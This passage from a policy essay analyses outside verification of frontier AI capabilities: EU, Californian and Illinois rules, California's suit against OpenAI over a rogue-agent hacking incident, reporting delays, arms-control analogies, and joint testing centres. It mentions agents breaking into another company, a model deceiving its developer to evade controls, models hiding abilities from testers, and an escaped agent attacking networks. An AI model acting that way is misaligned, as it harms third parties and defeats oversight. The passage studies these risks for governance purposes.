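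The EU's rules are stricter in formal proceedings. The Commission can make a company justify its claim to secrecy for each document and describe what it has removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if an overriding interest justifies it. The company has a week to object, after which the Commission must give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing the information. A body outside the company can therefore overrule it, but members of the public still have no right to demand the secret.

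Under the same rules, a company accused of an infringement can't read other parties' secrets, but its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the complete file, on condition that they don't pass the secrets on. A board or court could use a similar arrangement to let an independent expert examine a disputed threshold test.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) identifies the state's general Unfair Competition Law. Neither report mentions SB 53, and the suit does not appear to be based on the duties in that law.

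Disclosure also matters to the case because the state accuses OpenAI of "misleading statements to consumers and the public", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Whether a company lied about its safety is a different legal question from whether it filed the documents a safety law requires.

SB 53 might not cover the attack, in which hundreds of agents broke into another company, because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as the Illinois law does. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm generally counts only if it comes from a risk on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

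Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget reports that he is also seeking $2,500 per violation. If each of the roughly 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, so the other remedies probably matter more. The changes Engadget describes are monitoring systems and secure test environments, and do not include an outside check of what OpenAI's models can do.

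The case also shows that a state may learn little even when it asks for information. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop, quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will keep working with the Attorney General's office. It also objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested the allegations.

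### Federal proposals and voluntary promises

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would impose stronger duties. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Of the American laws and proposals discussed here, this bill would most clearly require someone outside the company to test what a model can do. Anthropic's draft bill is narrower because it would let a judge suspend a model only over an imminent and very large threat.

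The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. Its pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator is voluntary, and a review of paperwork alone could apparently satisfy it.

The government institutes in Britain and the United States test dangerous capabilities directly, so their work is better evidence about a threshold than an Illinois audit would be. But they test under voluntary agreements, so a developer could decline the next test.

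### Why most laws stop at compliance

This choice has practical reasons behind it. An auditor can compare a company's conduct with a written policy, and a court can review the comparison. Some dangerous capabilities still have no agreed test, and a test written into law could be out of date within months. Qualified verifiers are also scarce. The software industry group BSA made a related objection to SB 813, calling it premature to set up state-approved verifiers before California had decided which uses of AI need them.

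The objection applies more strongly to compulsory verification than to SB 813 itself. A state that waits until it needs verifiers will have nobody to send, so it makes sense to designate and supervise them beforehand. A law could also require developers to hire a designated verifier for a capability check and let the verifier choose the method.

The main danger of checking only for compliance is that it rewards vague promises. A developer whose framework sets a numerical threshold can break the law by ignoring it, while one that promises to consider "significant" risks faces much less legal risk. Publishing frameworks puts some pressure on developers to be more specific, because customers and journalists can compare companies, but the low scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest that this pressure was weak in 2025.

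### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Who must verify | Filed with officials | Published | Maximum penalty | Must an outsider check a capability threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The company, plus independent evaluators if it signed the Code | Model Report, almost unredacted, from signatories | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions. The Commission may also test |
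| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Nobody outside | Summaries on internal use; incident reports | Framework and model reports, with redactions | $1 million per violation | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | An auditor seeks designation or sells covered audits | Nobody has to hire a verifier | Verifiers' annual reports; auditors' details | Designation criteria; register of auditors | Loss of designation or registration; referral to the Attorney General | No |
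| Illinois SB 315 | As for SB 53 | An independent auditor every year from 2028 | Summaries on internal use; incident reports; redacted audit report | Framework, model reports and redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No, unless the developer's framework promises it |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, from January 2027 | Nobody outside | Incident reports within 72 hours | Safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No |
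| White House Accord | A company signs | An outside auditor or evaluator, by promise only | No legal duty | No legal duty | None | No |
| UK and US institute testing | A developer agrees | The institute, by agreement | Whatever the agreement covers | Whatever the parties agree to release | None | No, but the institutes often do |

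## Whether outside verification prevents strategic shocks

Few laws require outside checks of AI capabilities, so supporters have to persuade governments and companies that the checks are worth having. Their most ambitious claim is that rivals who can trust these checks will surprise each other less.

A new capability that changes the balance of power or security is a strategic shock only if it surprises people. If a government has expected for a year that a rival's model will soon be able to break into well-defended networks, the model's arrival is bad news but not a strategic shock. Outside verification can at most change when people learn about the capability and how far they believe what they hear; it can't stop the capability from arriving.

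### The argument and its weak points

The argument has four premises:

1. Shocks happen because a developer, or its government, knows what a model can do before anyone else does.
2. A credible signal from outside the developer shortens that gap.
3. People who have had a warning react less rashly.
4. The signal doesn't itself help a rival to catch up or attack.

The first premise is only partly true, because sometimes the developer doesn't know either. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack a week late. At other times people have the information and ignore it. The Soviet Union announced in 1955 that it planned to launch a satellite, and the launch two years later still shocked the American public. A second team of testers may find an ability that the developer missed, but they can't stop people from ignoring it. If a rule agreed beforehand gives a finding automatic consequences, it matters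 less whether people ignore it.

On the second premise, a signal can be wrong, and a false "not crossed" may be worse than no signal because people relax. A verifier can also test only the models it receives. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that model tests can't work when development is entirely secret. Earlier notice would help with the models that developers declare. Belfield suggests that companies could report a large training run's dates, computing power, training data and expected capability before it starts. These facts should be roughly consistent, and officials can ask questions if they aren't. OpenAI's August warning about Astra, 27 days before the release began, suggests that early notice is practical, though it came from the developer, not a verifier.

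Belfield supports the third premise by arguing that governments without warning have to scramble, and may overreact with badly judged clampdowns. This is plausible for a developer's own government, which can use early warning to strengthen cyber defences or prepare public services. It is less plausible for a rival state, which may fear falling behind permanently if it learns another country's model can automate AI research. It could respond by skipping its own safety tests, stealing the weights or sabotaging a data centre, and an earlier warning would give it more time to do so.

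Supporters of verification can reply that the rival will probably learn that a threshold has been crossed anyway, and that the gap will be wider if it learns late. A credible finding that a threshold has not been crossed can also remove a mistaken reason to race. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had very few. The United States then deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway, so reassurance doesn't always stop a race.

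The third premise therefore seems sound for home governments and allies but doubtful for rivals. It would be stronger if rivals exchanged results on fixed dates, so that neither could interpret the timing as a threat, and if each report also listed the precautions in force.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the signal contains. A signal that reports only that a developer has crossed a threshold gives rivals no method, but it does prove that the goal is achievable and show thieves which developer to target. Belfield accepts that competitors might change their release plans in response to early notice, and that naming a data centre might invite a cyberattack. He replies that the largest data centres are increasingly hard to hide, and that companies can give full details to their home government alone. A developer that needs six weeks to improve its security has a good reason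 to delay public news for that long, but much less reason to delay telling its own government.

There is very little direct evidence for the argument as a whole. In no publicly known case has a government received an outsider's verified report about a rival's model and reacted more calmly because of it. Supporters rely on reasoning, on analogies with weapons treaties, and on episodes such as Astra's release, where nobody can know what would have happened without the warning. Crisis exercises could provide some evidence if organisers gave two groups of officials the same scenario, gave only one group a verified report, and compared their decisions. Such an exercise would be artificial, but it would be cheap and would at least test the third premise.

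### What a reporting delay hides

If a measured ability doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) during a delay of *d* months. AISI's February estimate for cyber tasks, a doubling every 4.7 months, is close to the faster rate in the table.

| Delay | Growth if the ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
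| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 9 months | 4.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |

Suppose a verifier finds that a developer's best model can do tasks that take a person ten hours. At the faster rate, the developer's newest model could do 17-hour tasks if the verifier's report takes three months to appear, and 28-hour tasks if it takes six.

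The time between tests adds to the delay. If a verifier tests every six months and reports three months later, the latest published result is between three and nine months old, so it does not reflect growth of 1.7 to 4.8 times. Either testing every three months or reporting immediately would reduce the worst case to 2.8 times. Open-weight models are on average only about four months behind the frontier, so a warning delayed by six months could reach the public after anyone can already download a model with that ability.

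The speed of detection also affects whether an agreement lasts. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can keep cooperating if each can detect and punish cheating. The sooner they detect it, the less a cheater gains. In nuclear agreements, the time a state would need to build a weapon affects how often inspectors have to visit. The AI equivalent would be the time a developer needs to reach the threshold after a check last found it below.

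These growth factors describe test results, and a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't twice as powerful. They apply only to one collection of tasks at one success rate. A state's power also depends on how many copies of the model it can run, whether its staff can rely on them for real work, and how good the other side's defences are. If two rivals improve at the same rate, the delay hides growth on both sides, but the ratio between their capabilities stays the same.

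A small improvement can matter a lot. In AISI's mock corporate attack, Mythos Preview completed less than 40% more steps on average than the next best model, but it was the first to finish, and a model that finishes can steal the data. Officials can therefore use the growth factor to judge how out of date a report is, but they can't use it to work out how much the balance of power has changed.

### Why arms control is rare

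Two states that spend heavily on weapons would often be better off if both spent less. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to such a deal is monitoring. Each side has to see enough to be sure the other is complying, but not so much that the inspections threaten the other's security.

Suppose an inspector needs to visit 40 of a country's 50 missile sites to be confident that it isn't cheating. If the country believes that an enemy who had seen more than 20 sites could plan a successful attack, no number of visits will satisfy both sides, and they will probably keep building missiles even if neither wants to.

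Harack and colleagues give two real examples of the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting sensitive information. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have to collect information, possibly including trade secrets, from the civilian biotechnology industry. The trade-off is milder when a check reveals nothing beyond compliance, and it disappears if the other side's spies already know everything the check would reveal.

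AI looks like a hard case. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) draws on Vaynman and Volpe's work on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and each inspection is likely to reveal more when the technology is closely integrated into the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about controls on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and think those could work even if the trade-off between verification and secrecy were less than ideal.

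*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that the nuclear comparison is useful because inspectors in both fields have to protect secrets, oversee companies as well as governments, and count dual-use items across a whole country. It also predicts that states would not accept verification as costly for AI as for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority at the time.

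### Checking chemical plants and warheads without revealing them

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the trade-off through managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host country can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. In return, it must make a reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is harmless. Any member can demand such an inspection at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. But as Scher notes, no country has yet demanded one, so nobody knows how well it would work in a real dispute.

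Managed access depends on the host being able to hide secrets without hiding the evidence inspectors need. At a chemical plant, inspectors can still test for nerve agent when a control panel is covered. In an AI model, the same weights produce both the commercial abilities and the dangerous ones, so the host can't hide one and show the other. Chemists also have an agreed list of substances and reliable tests for them, while experts on AI risk still disagree about what counts as significant help to a novice. A copy of the weights can also be moved overnight, unlike a chemical plant.

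Nuclear scientists have designed information barriers to show that a closed container holds a warhead without revealing the warhead's design. A detector measures the radiation, and a sealed computer checks it against agreed conditions, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspector sees only a green or red light. The host worries that the equipment contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector worries that it contains a switch that turns the light green, so both have to examine it. There are much the same worries about secure enclaves.

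But plutonium emits radiation whatever its owner does, while a model's score depends on the testers' skill and perhaps on whether the model performs at its full ability. A green light from a test of a warhead container is therefore better evidence than one from a test of an AI model.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a more elegant method in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The inspector first chooses a warhead that is almost certainly real, for example one from a deployed missile, then tests whether a second object is identical to it. The equipment fires neutrons at each object and counts how many pass through at many positions. These counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads a starting count into each detector.

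| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting count, which only the host knows | 700 | 350 |
| Neutrons passing through a real warhead | 300 | 650 |
| Total for a real warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons passing through a fake | 420 | 500 |
| Total for the fake | 1,120 | 850 |

The numbers here are invented. A fake warhead gives uneven totals, while a real one gives 1,000 everywhere, apart from random variation, so the inspector learns nothing about the real warhead's shape.

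The host could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the known warhead. If the host has rigged one set for the fake, there is a 50% chance that it ends up behind the known warhead and exposes the trick. After five rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is about 3%. In 2016 Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the idea with metal cubes in place of warheads.

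This method shows that two objects are the same. For model weights, comparing hashes does that far more easily. A threshold check evaluates a new model that differs from every earlier one, so there is no reference object to match. Deleting a verified set of weights also leaves any other copies intact, unlike dismantling a verified warhead, which eliminates it.

An article on the security website War on the Rocks makes a broader criticism, calling the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A country that believes winning the AI race would bring a lasting monopoly may have no similar reason to hold back, however good the inspections are.

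### Proposals for verification between states

Baker and colleagues want states to be able to check compliance with rules such as a requirement to test, before wide deployment, whether a new model can help with weapons of mass destruction. They propose six layers of verification and expect that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a state that cheated would have to defeat all six.

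| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | States may not trust the chips' suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare the data passing between chips with what the owner declared | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
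| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computing use, and a trusted set of computers repeats samples of the declared work | Somebody has to make and install the sensors and build the trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
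| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Harack and colleagues propose checking models in a neutral data centre, preferably in a third country, that the two states would build, inspect and guard together. One state would send an encrypted model, with a cryptographic commitment to show it was the right one, and the other would send its secret tests. The centre would run the tests and release only the verdict.

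When automated tests give unclear answers, human assessors could examine the material inside the centre and send out a single yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. The assessors would still remember what they had seen, so they might have to agree not to work for AI companies for several years. In the most extreme version, they would live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues concede would be unworkable in most situations.

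The centre would also need protection from its host country, which could always seize it by force. Each side might therefore reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory. There is no publicly known way to secure the centre against the most capable state attackers, and the researchers say it might be infeasible.

Estimates of the time and cost of verification vary widely. Harack and colleagues think that verification devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computers. They expect that states could verify rules about data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but not rules about AI weapons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree about whether hardware-based checks between states are possible,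 with views ranging from production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". A pilot costing tens of millions of dollars would be cheap by the standards of national defence and would show which view was closer to the truth.

### From computing use to capability

Most of these layers would show a state what its rival's computers were doing, but not what the resulting model could do. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat much of the problem as identifying the right model, data and code to test, and they leave it to others to decide whether a given test score shows that a model is safe.

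The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor substitute for testing what it can do. Scher notes that researchers can't yet reliably predict how the inputs to a model will affect its abilities. He also cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. A country could therefore improve its methods in secret, then train a stronger model while staying within an agreed computing limit.

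Scher thinks that a model's measured performance in direct tests can only show a need for further investigation. Nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do. This problem also affects verification between friendly parties, but a rival state has more reason to exploit it.

Several additions would help to connect the two kinds of check:

- **The right model.** Computing records should show that the model under test came from the largest training run, so that a state can't submit a weaker decoy.
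- **Elicitation by the rival.** The other side's experts should be able to train the model further inside the neutral centre, which would then delete the altered copy.
- **Checks on the tests.** Harack and colleagues call for ways to show that a secret test does what its owner claims and doesn't have another purpose, such as extracting trade secrets.
- **Measured failure rates.** Each state could train some models to hide an ability and challenge the other's testers to find it. After enough rounds, both would know roughly how often the tests miss.

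The hidden-ability trials are probably the best place to start. They could use old models, so they would expose no valuable secrets, and two laboratories could begin without a treaty. Repeated failure would show that no state should rely on the tests yet, though success would not prove that testers could find a hidden ability in a stronger model.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The closest thing to an arrangement between the two leading AI powers began when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. According to both governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence",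 where the Chinese text said "AI".

In November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the National Committee on US-China Relations that work on the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that he also expected the countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which is the part of the plan most relevant to capability thresholds. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the alert channel was still under development on 12 November.

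Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report, says the details of the channel were due to be settled in the following days. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

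None of these November reports describes a warning sent through the channel or a model that both countries had tested. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls continued.

The channel may also have little information to share. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an opinion article from October, Lee and Hedlin argue that neither country's leading companies currently supply what it would need. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing agency has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute. China's government has broad powers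 over its companies, but it divides oversight of AI among several bodies and has no specialised central testing institute.

Even a well-supplied incident channel could not replace a threshold check, because neither government would learn from it what the other's next model could do. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, and the receiving government has to trust the sender's account. A report could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese network and Beijing suspected the attack was deliberate.

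The two governments could add such information gradually. When a national institute finishes testing a model, it could send the other country the claim it tested, the verdict and a fingerprint of the weights. The recipient couldn't confirm the verdict at first. But if the two countries later built a neutral data centre, the recipient could retest the model there, using the fingerprint to check that it was the same one, and find out whether the institute had reported honestly.
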